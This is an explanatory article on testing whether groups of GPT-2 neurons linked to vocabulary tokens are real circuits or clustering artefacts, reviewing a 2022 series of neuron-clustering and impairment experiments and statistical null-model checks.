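# Groups of neurons and vocabulary tokens in GPT-2: how to test whether they are circuits or products of clustering

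## Neurons, tokens and what counts as a circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI published in 2019. Each model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Each contains tens or hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons. Researchers have tried several ways of pairing these neurons with particular words. One way is to group neurons by the words for which they seem to matter. Early attempts appear in informal posts from 2022. One of these, *progress report 2*, traced importance down to single neurons in GPT-2 XL, though its author was not yet confident that the code was right. Another way uses the neuron's own weights, as with a neuron in GPT-2 Large linked to the word "an". With either method, it remains to be shown whether a group of such neurons does a job inside the model. The group may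 only reflect how somebody counted and partitioned the data, since most clustering algorithms return clusters even when the data has no real groups.

The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) counts GPT-2 among the field's "model organisms". Many groups study this same small, open model, as geneticists study the fruit fly, and can check one another's results.

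### Next-token prediction and the four sizes

A token is the unit in which GPT-2 reads and produces text: a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, a punctuation mark. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, set the vocabulary at 50,257 tokens. They trained the models on about 8 million web documents with a single objective, to give high probability to each token given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities:

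p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

GPT-2's vocabulary can contain several tokens for the same word. Hugging Face, which distributes the models, shows in its *GPT-2* documentation that "Hello" at the start of a text and " Hello" after a space are separate tokens. Capitalized and lowercase forms also have separate tokens, so a common word such as "on" often has four, and anyone who links a neuron to the word "on" has to specify which token they mean.

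The four models differ in depth (number of layers) and width (length of the vectors they work with). Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.configuration_gpt2* sets the number of neurons in each layer to four times the width. Multiplying that by the number of layers gives the totals below.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
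| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6B | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

The parameter counts come from *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025). Radford and colleagues gave slightly lower counts for the same models (117M for the smallest, 1,542M for the largest), and both sets are in use. For *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's announcement of that work also gives the model's total as 307,200 neurons.

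### From the residual stream to a probability

At each position in the text, GPT-2 maintains a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as a vector for the token at that position. Each layer updates it in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, then a feed-forward step, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. Each step adds its output to the stream rather than replacing what is there. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist writes every connection as x + f(x), where f is the part the model learns.

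The neurons at issue here are the hidden units of the MLP. In the notation of Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, a neuron has input weights w_in, a bias b and output weights w_out, and it does two things:

activation = GELU(w_in · x + b)

contribution = activation × w_out

Here x is the residual stream after layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. GELU is the function z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An input of 2 gives about 1.95 and an input of −2 gives about −0.05, so the neuron passes on strong positive inputs and almost entirely blocks strong negative ones. The input weights therefore determine when the neuron is active. The neuron then adds its vector of output weights, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The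 MLP's output is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 neurons contribute to one vector of 768 numbers.

After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u_t for each token t. The result is one score, or logit, per token:

logit_t = u_t · LayerNorm(x_final)

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7.

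These formulas suggest that the dot product of w_out and u_t, known as congruence, roughly measures how much an active neuron raises or lowers the logit of token t. The measure is only approximate because the final normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on everything else in the stream. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes layer normalisation as an obstacle to interpretability for this sort of reason, and reports that fine-tuning can remove it from every GPT-2 model with only a small increase in loss (0.03 for GPT-2 XL).

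### Three links between a neuron and a token

The prompt "The year after 1969 is", which the token "1970" completes, follows a template that *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) proposed for testing neurons in GPT-2 XL. People who say that a neuron "is about" 1970 may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the neuron fires on "1970", which is to say that its activation is high at the position where "1970" appears in the text. Gurnee and colleagues found many such neurons, mostly in the first two layers. But at that position the model predicts the next token, perhaps a comma, so such a neuron need not make "1970" itself more likely anywhere.

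People who link a neuron to the token "1970" may mean that the neuron raises that token's probability. In this case the neuron's output weights point towards the token's unembedding vector, and the text need not contain "1970". One neuron in Gurnee and colleagues' version of GPT-2 Medium raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050 and barely changes those of most other tokens.

Or they may mean that the neuron matters on prompts whose answer is 1970. To test this, one changes the neuron while the model processes "The year after 1969 is" and measures the probability of "1970". The effect can be indirect. A neuron might fire on "1969", two positions before the answer, and influence the answer through a later attention head. Sharkey and colleagues point out that multiplying by the unembedding measures only a component's direct effect on the output, and that detecting effects through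 later layers requires an intervention.

The distinction matters in practice. Some of what Gurnee and colleagues call suppression neurons lower the logits of year tokens, yet fire far more often when the next token is a year. The researchers guess that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. Someone counting co-occurrences would correctly associate such a neuron with years, but could easily get the sign of its effect wrong.

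Another neuron, in the last layer of the same model, has almost no direct effect on any logit. When the researchers increased its activation, the final vector grew, the normalisation shrank the rest of the vector, and the output distribution flattened. An ablation might well show that this neuron matters on prompts about 1970, but it would also matter on many other prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues studied versions of GPT-2 Small and Medium that a Stanford group had trained from scratch with different random seeds. A neuron in these models therefore does not correspond to the neuron at the same layer and index in OpenAI's weights.

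### Ablation, activation patching and KL divergence

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, often zero or the neuron's average over many texts, and then running the rest of the model with that value. Using zero removes the neuron's whole contribution, while using the average removes only the part that varied from text to text.

Activation patching takes the replacement activation from a second run. In Sharkey and colleagues' example, one copies an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment tests. Here both prompts ask for a city, so the experiment can't show which components carry the information that the answer should be a city. A narrower version, path patching, changes only what one component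 passes to one other component.

An intervention alters probabilities across the vocabulary, and KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) sums up the alteration in one number. With P the original distribution and Q the altered one,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) × ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

Suppose a model predicts the next token after "The year after 1969 is" with probabilities of 0.7 for "1970", 0.2 for "1971" and 0.1 for "the", and ablating a neuron changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms of the KL divergence are 0.2355, −0.0811 and −0.0693, which sum to about 0.085. Identical distributions give zero. Swapping P and Q gives 0.092. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, as *interpreting GPT* acknowledged after a reader's comment.

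If a different ablation leaves "1970" at 0.7 but moves the others to 0.05 and 0.25, the divergence is 0.186, more than twice as large, although the right answer is exactly as likely as before. A large KL divergence shows that a neuron affects the model's predictions, but its effect on a particular token has to be measured separately.

### Four claims of rising strength

With these tools one can spell out what a researcher might be asserting about neurons and tokens, and what would count against it.

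The weakest claim is *statistical association*, meaning that a neuron's activity, or its measured importance, goes with a token more often than chance would predict. The claim fails if the link disappears on fresh text or if randomly chosen neurons show it just as strongly. Even this claim is harder to support than it seems. Huang and colleagues used new sentences to test 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored best. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted its description, and only half of the phrases it fired on fitted the description. One neuron described as responding to four-digit years did not fire on "2003".

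One of their comparisons is more instructive about groups. They trained a simple classifier (a weighted sum) to predict from one or more neurons whether a text contained the concept. With one neuron whose description fit the concept, the classifier scored 0.60 on F1, a combined accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.29 with a random neuron. With sixteen neurons, it scored 0.73 when they were picked for their meaning and 0.69 when they were picked at random from a layer. Because the random group did nearly as well, a group's ability to predict a concept is very little evidence that the group is special.

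A stronger claim is that the neuron has a *causal effect* on the token, meaning that changing the neuron changes the token's probability. This claim fails if ablating or patching the neuron does not change that probability on prompts where the association is strong. In a stricter test of the same kind, Huang and colleagues copied a neuron's value from one prompt into another. If the neuron carries the concept, the model's behaviour should follow the copied value, but they found no evidence that it did.

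That result does not rule out groups, however. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons, and warn that redundant paths complicate ablation studies. If five neurons do the same work, removing all five may have a large effect even if removing one has almost none.

A third claim is therefore that a *group is necessary and specific*, meaning that removing the whole group substantially harms the prediction of its own tokens and harms the prediction of other tokens much less. The claim fails if the group's tokens are still predicted well after the removal, if the prediction of other tokens is harmed as badly, or if removing a random set of neurons with the same number per layer and similar activity does equal damage.

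The most demanding claim is that the group is a *circuit*, meaning a set of connected components that together carry out an identified computation. The neurons in such a group must affect one another. If a researcher cuts the connections between them and the computation doesn't change, the claim is false, even if the group is necessary and specific. The neurons may be pushing the same logits in parallel. Gurnee and colleagues suggest something similar for neurons related to years: each has its own errors, but their sum gives a steadier estimate than any one of them. Such an ensemble would be a real mechanism, but not a circuit among its members. Neurons in the same layer cannot form a circuit on their own, because none of them receives another's output during a single pass through the model.

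Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated a connection between one neuron and one attention head in their retrained GPT-2 Medium. When they deleted a layer-4 neuron's contribution from the input of a single layer-5 head, the head attended less to the marker at the start of the text, where heads tend to attend when they contribute little, and its output grew. This experiment does not show a group of token-related neurons working together.

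### Polysemantic neurons and disjoint groups

Many clustering methods assign each neuron to exactly one group, but there is reason to doubt that GPT-2's neurons divide up this way. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it has several unrelated roles, and Sharkey and colleagues cite polysemanticity as a main reason why single neurons make poor units of analysis. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as few of them are active at once. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it cannot have a separate neuron for every token.

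If a neuron helps to predict both years and opening brackets, a clustering algorithm that assigns each neuron to only one group might put it with the years. Ablating the bracket group would then harm bracket prediction less than ablating the full mechanism would, because the shared neuron is missing from it, and ablating the year group would harm bracket prediction as well as year prediction. Both groups would do badly on tests of necessity and specificity even if the model contained two real, overlapping mechanisms.

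It is hard to say how common this is in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs across five separately trained copies of a model, which they expected to be the ones with a single clear role. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed their threshold, and in GPT-2 Small 4.16% did. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and a neuron that misses it may still have only one role. Still, these figures offer little support for giving every neuron a single label.

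The same study also found some evidence for the other side, in the form of clusters of neurons that all promote or suppress the same tokens. However, very few of these apparent duplicates had near-identical weights. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, which is that such neurons handle the same common features but each also handles its own set of rarer ones. If that is right, a group will look most coherent on the frequent tokens that dominate any sample of text, and a test on rare tokens would be more likely to show its members doing unrelated work.

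## The 2022 clustering of GPT-2 neurons by token, and the attempt to impair the clusters

Nathan Helm-Burger, a data scientist retraining as an AI safety researcher, wrote the 2022 posts that grouped GPT-2's neurons by token. He published them as progress reports on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post early work. In *Progress Report 1*, from March 2022, he wrote that a grant from the Long Term Future Fund was paying for his career change. He wanted to practise interpretability research and gather evidence that he was good at it. The first post covers small two-layer models he had trained himself, and he turned to GPT-2 XL in the second.

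The series is a working diary, so it would be unfair to judge it as a paper. Helm-Burger went from measuring single neurons to damaging groups of them, and was open about what failed. Anyone who clusters neurons by token has to make most of the same choices.

### Causal tracing, from layers down to neurons

The measurements came from causal tracing, a method for finding where in a model a fact has its effect. Causal tracing is part of *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, a project that overwrites single facts by changing a model's weights. The project's code runs on GPT-2 XL and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

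Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Paris". Causal tracing uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Paris" drops.
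3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one stored activation back in its place and lets the model carry on from there.

The score for that activation is the amount of probability it brings back:

effect = P_restored("Paris") − P_corrupted("Paris")

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.20 in the restored run. The effect is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. This is a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run uses a noised copy of the same prompt. A high score shows that restoring the activation helps the model in the corrupted run, but not that the model would do badly without it in the clean run, since other components might supply the same information.

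The original method restores a whole vector at one layer and one token position. Helm-Burger changed the code to score single neurons, and in *progress report 2* he described running it on the roughly 1,200 facts in ROME's demonstration notebook. He called the process "pretty slow". Restoring each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons separately, at one token position per fact, would take about 369 million runs.

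Nobody else had reviewed his code, and he hoped that any mistakes in it would be small enough to correct without undermining the general idea. Even if the code is correct, a neuron's place in the ranking may depend on the random noise drawn for that prompt, because one neuron out of 6,400 in a layer will usually change the probability of "Paris" very little. Repeating each trace with fresh noise would show how stable the ranking is, but he reports no such check.

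After looking at a couple of hundred plots, Helm-Burger described two patterns. In one, importance ran in a narrow band through many layers, and in the other, a single layer had a large share of it. Some plots showed both. In April he traced a passage from *Harry Potter* that repeats the unusual name "Dursley". The important neurons were so scattered that he could hardly make out a pattern, so he averaged the scores within each layer instead.

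*But is it really in Rome*, a post on the project's limits, warns that ROME's edits are finicky and that readers could infer too much from the results. Its author still hoped that such interventions would give people some more confidence in causal tracing. The immediate concern for the clusters is that any noise in the neuron scores affects every later step.

### From traces to a graph of neurons

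Early in April, Helm-Burger used the scores to form clusters. He first listed every link between a neuron and a token, weighted by the neuron's importance. This list is a bipartite graph, a graph with two kinds of node (here, neurons and tokens) in which every edge joins one of each kind.

He does not specify in his list of steps which token a neuron is linked to. The natural reading is that he linked neurons to answers, so a neuron has an edge to "Paris" if it matters on prompts that "Paris" completes. But causal tracing also gives a separate score for each position in the prompt, so he may have linked neurons to prompt tokens such as "Tower". If he used answers, the initial set of 1,200 facts could cover at most 1,200 tokens, about 2.4% of GPT-2's vocabulary, and fewer if several facts share an answer. These tokens would all be answers to factual prompts, so the groups would reveal little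 about how the model predicts "the" or a closing bracket.

Next he converted the neuron-token graph into a graph of neurons alone. This step is called projection, and he used a ready-made function from NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The documentation of NetworkX's *collaboration_weighted_projected_graph* gives the rule, which for neurons u and v amounts to

w(u, v) = Σ 1 / (d_k − 1)

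where the sum runs over the tokens k that have edges to both neurons, and d_k is the number of neurons with an edge to token k. The physicist Mark Newman introduced the rule in 2001 for scientists who write papers together. Two people who write a paper alone probably know each other well, while two of a hundred co-authors may never have met. In the same way, a token with only two neurons adds 1 to the link between them, and a token with 101 neurons adds just 0.01 to the link between any two of them.

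Under this rule, a neuron with an edge to token k shares that token with d_k − 1 other neurons and gets a link weight of 1/(d_k − 1) from each, for a total of 1. A neuron's total link weight is therefore the number of tokens it shares with at least one other neuron, regardless of how many neurons share each token.

However, the formula ignores the importance scores and uses only whether an edge exists. In the NetworkX source code, the function counts each shared token's neighbours and never uses the edge weights. Unless Helm-Burger modified the function, a neuron that restored half of the lost probability counted as much as one that barely made the list.

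The graph therefore depends heavily on the rule for admitting an edge. If he had kept every score, however small, every neuron in a layer would have an edge to every token, every pair of neurons would have the same weight, and there would be no groups to find. He must have kept only some of the links, presumably the strongest. With a cutoff of 0.01, for example, a score of 0.011 would count in full and a score of 0.009 would not count at all. He doesn't report the cutoff, or whether changing it would change the groups.

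The weights could have been kept. NetworkX has a more general projection function that accepts any weighting rule, and one of its worked examples adds up the weights of the edges that connect two nodes to their shared neighbours.

### Modularity and the Louvain algorithm

To divide the neurons into groups, Helm-Burger used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for a partition with high modularity. Modularity compares the edge weight inside the groups with the weight one would expect there if the edges fell at random while each node kept its total. Write m for the total edge weight in the graph, L_c for the weight of the edges inside group c, and K_c for the sum of the total link weights of the neurons in c. Then

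Q = Σ [ L_c / m − (K_c / 2m)² ]

with the sum running over the groups. Putting all the neurons in one group gives Q = 0.

A toy case with six neurons and three tokens shows how projection and partition work together. Token 1 has edges to neurons A, B and C, token 2 to C and D, and token 3 to D, E and F. Tokens 1 and 3 each have three neurons, so they add 1/2 to the link between every pair of their neurons. Token 2 has two neurons, so it adds 1 to the link between C and D. The total weight of all links is 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 4. The links of C and D add up to 2 for each neuron, and those of the other four neurons add up to 1 each.

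For the partition ABC/DEF, each group contains edge weight 1.5 and has K = 4, so

Q = 2 × [ 1.5/4 − (4/8)² ] = 2 × (0.375 − 0.25) = 0.25

No other partition of this graph does better, yet it separates C from D, the two neurons with the heaviest link of all.

| Partition | Modularity | C and D together? |
|---|---|---|
| ABC / DEF | 0.25 | No |
| AB / CD / EF | 0.125 | Yes |
| ABCD / EF | 0.125 | Yes |
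| All six in one group | 0 | Yes |

If the model uses C and D together to predict token 2, the best partition by this measure would split that mechanism by putting C and D in separate groups. Each group would be real in the sense that its members share a token. But a token links all of its neurons to one another in the projected graph, so dense patches appear even if the original edges are random. A value of Q therefore means little until one compares it with a null model, a randomised version of the same data.

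Louvain may also miss the best partition. As the documentation for NetworkX's *louvain_communities* describes it, the algorithm starts with every node in a group of its own and then tries moving each node into a neighbouring group, choosing the move that raises modularity most. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single node and starts again. The gain from moving a lone neuron with total link weight k into a group c, to which it has links of weight w, is

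ΔQ = w/m − K_c × k / (2m²)

If the algorithm begins with neuron C, joining A or B would raise modularity by 0.0625 and joining D would raise it by 0.125, so C joins D. A then pairs with B, and E with F. The algorithm stops at AB/CD/EF, with half the best modularity, because moving any single neuron or merging any groups would not raise it. If the algorithm begins with A instead, it can reach ABC/DEF. The order in which it considers the neurons can therefore change how it groups them.

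Helm-Burger used the python-louvain package, whose *community API* documentation describes the output as the partition which "maximises the modularity (or try..)", meaning that it may not reach the maximum. The package lets users fix the random seed, so one can rerun the partition with many seeds and keep only the groups that recur. Helm-Burger doesn't mention doing this.

He partitioned each layer separately. Neurons in the same layer receive no input from one another, so the members of a group cannot form a circuit among themselves. Partitioning this way would also split the narrow bands of importance he had seen running through many layers into one piece per layer, and nothing in the graph would show that the pieces belonged together.

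### Attaching tokens to the clusters

At this point each cluster was a list of neurons without a label. To label one, Helm-Burger took each token in turn and added up the strengths of its edges to the neurons in the cluster:

strength(cluster, token) = Σ importance(neuron, token)

This step uses the importance scores, which were not used to form the groups. In the toy case, suppose token 2's edges have strengths of 0.3 to C and 0.1 to D. The token then attaches to ABC with strength 0.3 and to DEF with strength 0.1. Someone who read only the strongest labels would associate it with ABC, although two of that group's three neurons have no edge to it.

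A plain sum also favours large clusters and common tokens. Three hundred neurons with edges of 0.01 to a token add up to 3, while five neurons with edges of 0.5 add up to only 2.5. A token that appears in many of the traced prompts can have a high total in many clusters. Dividing by the cluster's size and by the token's total strength would correct for both biases. Without such a correction, a readable list of tokens beside a cluster may reflect the choice of prompts more than anything the neurons have in common.

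Helm-Burger knew the method was rough and listed improvements. He wanted traces on more contexts and better ways to group them, for instance by part of speech or by a word's meaning in its sentence, because grouping by token alone mixes different senses of a word. He planned to cluster across layers as well as within them, and to build interactive plots in which clusters with similar tokens would have similar colours and positions.

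Another idea was to use the method that Daniel Filan and colleagues had applied to other neural networks, replacing Louvain with spectral clustering and judging the result by its n-cut. The n-cut adds up, over all groups, the share of each group's link weight that leads out of the group, so a lower value means a cleaner division. Spectral clustering requires the user to choose the number of groups in advance, and he wondered whether to try many numbers and keep the one with the lowest n-cut. But merging two groups never raises the n-cut, so this search would tend to pick the smallest number tried. In the toy graph, for example, ABC/DEF has an n-cut of 0.5 and AB/CD/EF has one of 1.5.

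### From tokens to topics

The plan changed later in April, when Helm-Burger (2022) wrote in *Progress Report 5* that he hoped to revisit the clustering using text samples that already had topic labels. He could then tag each cluster with its most strongly related topic, which he expected would make the clusters easier to interpret.

This change makes the clusters harder to test. The model predicts tokens, so a claim about a token cluster can be tested directly by damaging the cluster and measuring the token's probability. A topic has no single logit, so testing a topic cluster requires choosing words to stand for the topic, and the result depends partly on that choice.

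In a post that summer, he said his ultimate goal was to find "sub-models" inside a network, such as one for deception, and then rerun an important decision with one of them ablated to see what changed. He added that he was still a long way from being able to do this. The experiments he reported in September 2022 were a first attempt at the ablation.

### The impairment tests

Helm-Burger decided to weaken his clusters rather than remove them outright, and he tried three ways of doing so:

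- *Noise:* he added Gaussian random values to the activations. He gives their range as −1 to 1, and he multiplied them by an intensity setting.
- *Negative noise:* he generated the same kind of noise but subtracted its maximum, so that every added value was zero or below.
- *Scaling:* he multiplied the activations by a number between 0 and 1.

For test material, he took Wikipedia articles on a topic and extracted keywords typical of it. Each prompt was the passage leading up to a keyword, usually one to three sentences long, and the keyword was the correct answer. He measured the model's loss and accuracy on those answers. He also had two sets of internet comments, one toxic and one harmless.

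He hypothesized that the model would get worse as the impairment became more intense, and that its performance would drop more on the impaired cluster's topic than on other topics.

| Test | Impaired cluster | Topics compared | Samples per topic | Method | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Toxic comments, about 2% of neurons in each layer | Toxic comments, harmless comments, Athlete | 150 | Noise, scaling | Just after the MLP |
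| Second | Athlete, 2–3% of neurons in each layer | Athlete, Artist, Company | 800 | Noise, negative noise, scaling | Just after the MLP |
| Third | Toxic comments | Same as the first test | 150 | Noise | Just before the MLP |

The results fit the first hypothesis well, with performance falling in smooth curves as the intensity of the damage rose. The second hypothesis failed in all three tests. Damaging the toxic-comments cluster did not hurt performance on toxic comments more than on the other topics, and damaging the Athlete cluster did not hurt performance on athletes more than on artists or companies. Helm-Burger considered the second hypothesis disproven.

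He thought the smooth decline could itself be useful. For example, if two models both get full marks on a test, researchers could impair both and see which fails first.

He does not name the model used for these tests in the text of the post. It was very probably GPT-2 XL, which he had traced in the spring and planned to use for his next experiments. If so, 2–3% of the neurons is 128 to 192 per layer, or about 6,100 to 9,200 in the whole model.

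### How far the failed hypothesis reaches

Taken at face value, the tests are evidence against the claim that these two sets of neurons were specific to toxic comments and to athletes. They are not direct evidence about the token clusters from April, which Helm-Burger never reports having impaired. It is also unclear how closely the two kinds of cluster are related. He writes that he obtained the later ones by using ROME to alter individual weights, which is a different operation from restoring activations, and gives no further details of how he selected them.

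A more basic problem is that the impairment may not have acted on the neurons at all. In GPT-2 XL, an MLP layer has 6,400 neurons, but the vectors entering and leaving it have 1,600 numbers each. Helm-Burger writes that he disturbed the activation just after the MLP layer, before its result joins the residual stream, and in the third test just before the layer. If he meant this literally, he disturbed the 1,600-number vectors both times. Each number in the output mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer, so adding noise to 2% of the output's entries distorts a small part of what every neuron contributes, whatever topic the neuron might be linked to. This should cause a smooth general decline that is no worse for any particular topic, which is what he found.

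He may have been counting entries of this vector as "neurons" from the start. Causal tracing in its original form restores an MLP's whole output vector, and the simplest way to refine it would be to restore that vector one entry at a time. The clusters and the impairments would then involve the same units, but those units would be coordinates in the residual stream rather than neurons. He may instead have described the location loosely and disturbed the 6,400 activations, and only the code could show which he did.

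Even if the disturbance did reach the neurons, the three methods are not equally informative. Noise makes a neuron that is silent on an article about a company add random amounts of its output vector to the residual stream, so prediction on that article gets worse even if the neuron has nothing to do with companies. Negative noise lowers activations, and GELU never gives an output below about −0.17, so strong negative noise puts neurons into states that never occur in normal use. Scaling is the cleanest method because it leaves neurons at zero unchanged and reduces only active ones. If a cluster were active mainly on its own topic, scaling should have revealed it, so the failure of the scaling tests is the most informative part of the result.

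Helm-Burger does not report impairing a matched random set of neurons for comparison, which leaves two explanations open. His clusters may have contained neurons that matter for nearly all text, which a method for finding important neurons could easily select. In that case, impairing random neurons would have done less damage. Or the clusters may have been no different from any other 2% of the model, and impairing random neurons would have done about the same damage.

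Sample size limits the tests too. When accuracy is near 50%, a score from 150 prompts has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the difference between two topics has a standard error of nearly 6. The first and third tests could easily have missed a topic-specific effect of 5 points. The Athlete test is stronger because, with 800 prompts per topic, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.5 points. Comparisons between topics also need to account for baseline accuracy, because topics differ in difficulty and the same damage can lower accuracy more on one than on another.

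The breadth of the topics may also matter. While experimenting with ROME in the spring, Helm-Burger had noticed that he could change where the model placed the Eiffel Tower much more easily than where it placed the White House or California, and he wondered whether the model stores some facts more narrowly than others. "Athlete" is a far broader topic than any of these. The neurons that help to predict an athlete's nationality or year of birth presumably do the same for artists, so impairing them should harm predictions about both groups.

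Work on toxicity suggests that the choice of neurons matters a lot. In *Whispering Experts*, Apple researchers scored each neuron by how well it separates toxic sentences from others, then reduced its activation in proportion to that score. This cut toxicity by a factor of up to 2.2, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.72. The method worked on models from 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2 XL, to 40 billion. The two results don't contradict each other, because the Apple team measured the toxicity of generated text and Helm-Burger measured the prediction of keywords. But given the Apple result, his failure is weak evidence that no set of neurons could be specific to toxic language.

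By September Helm-Burger had found a paper on Neuron Shapley values, which he described as basically his own idea with a much better implementation, more efficient and with clearer code. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in performance from adding that neuron to a random selection of the others. Unlike a score from testing one neuron at a time, it gives some credit to a neuron whose function a near-duplicate can also perform, because some of the random selections leave the duplicate out. The published code worked only for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. He was adapting it to the MLP layers of transformers and planned to repeat the tests on the same datasets, but his grant period had ended and he was applying for jobs.

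## Checking whether a group is more than chance

Helm-Burger's impairment tests came after a long chain of steps, so when they failed it was hard to tell which step had caused the failure. A researcher can catch many problems before impairing any neurons. Most of the checks below need only the list of links between neurons and tokens, or between neurons and prompts. They test whether the groups have more structure than groups found in a randomised version of the same data.

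### Tidy groups from random links

Suppose a layer of GPT-2 XL had no structure, and for each of 1,200 tokens we picked 50 of the layer's 6,400 neurons at random and called them important. That would make 60,000 links between neurons and tokens. Projection then links every pair of the 50 neurons chosen for a token, which adds 1,225 links per token, or about 1.47 million in total. The average neuron would then be linked to about 440 others.

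Such density is a familiar problem in network science. *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks* (2016) reports that joining any two nodes that share a neighbour often gives a very dense network with an almost trivial structure. *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections* (2021) adds that nodes with many links in the original graph naturally share more neighbours than nodes with few.

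Partitioning can also make a random graph appear to have groups. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) showed that graphs with random links have high modularity. In its example, each pair of 200 nodes has a 2% chance of being linked. Seven groups of roughly equal size, chosen without looking at the links, would have about 8 internal links each. But there are more than 10^150 ways to choose such groups, and an algorithm that searches for the best division typically finds groups with about 36 internal links each. The resulting modularity is about 0.49, even though the graph has no real groups.

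They also give an approximate formula for the modularity of the best partition of a random graph, where S is the number of nodes and k is the average number of links per node:

Q_random ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/k)^(2/3)

For a large graph, the formula gives a modularity of 0.07 when nodes average 100 links, 0.34 when they average 10 and 0.63 when they average 4. Raising the cutoff for admitting a link makes the graph sparser and therefore raises modularity, even if the links are pure noise. The formula assumes that nodes have similar numbers of links. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* gives a corresponding estimate for graphs where they don't.

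### Rewiring the neuron-token graph

Neither formula fits a projected graph well, because projection produces sets of nodes that are all linked to each other. Randomising the data before projecting is safer. One picks two links at random, say from neuron A to "Paris" and from neuron B to "1970", and swaps their ends, so that A links to "1970" and B to "Paris". If either new link already exists, one skips the swap. After many swaps, every neuron still has its original number of tokens and every token its original number of neurons, but any pattern in which neurons link to which tokens is lost. One then projects and partitions the rewired graph as before and records its modularity. After 1,000 repetitions of the whole procedure, the p-value is the share of rewired graphs with modularity at least as high as the real graph's.

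The best partition of the six-neuron example from the previous section had a modularity of 0.25. There are 80 graphs, including the original, in which every neuron and token keeps the same number of links. The best partition scores 0.25 in 60 of them and 0.375 or more in the other 20. None of the rewired graphs is therefore less modular than the example, even though the example appeared to have two groups.

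Curveball, a faster algorithm for the same job, takes two neurons at a time and randomly redistributes the tokens that only one of them has. Catalano and Mantegna (2026) used it as the benchmark for three simpler null models in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, because only Curveball exactly preserves each node's number of links on both sides of the network. They stress that it is still a hypothesis about what "random" means.

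Rewiring works well for judging a whole partition but badly for judging single links. A layer of GPT-2 XL contains about 20.5 million pairs of neurons. If every pair with a p-value below 0.05 is accepted, about a million will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Catalano and Mantegna use, guards against this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. Estimating p-values at that threshold by rewiring would take about 410 million rewired graphs.

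The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a milder alternative that limits the expected share of false links among those accepted. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k links. *Beyond node strengths* (2026) applies it to graphs with weighted links, so a researcher could keep the importance scores that Helm-Burger's projection dropped. For each pair of nodes, the method adds up the weight they share and counts how often random networks, drawn from a null model fitted to the data, give at least as much. The correction can still be severe. For every ecological network in that study, at least one null model left no significant pairs.

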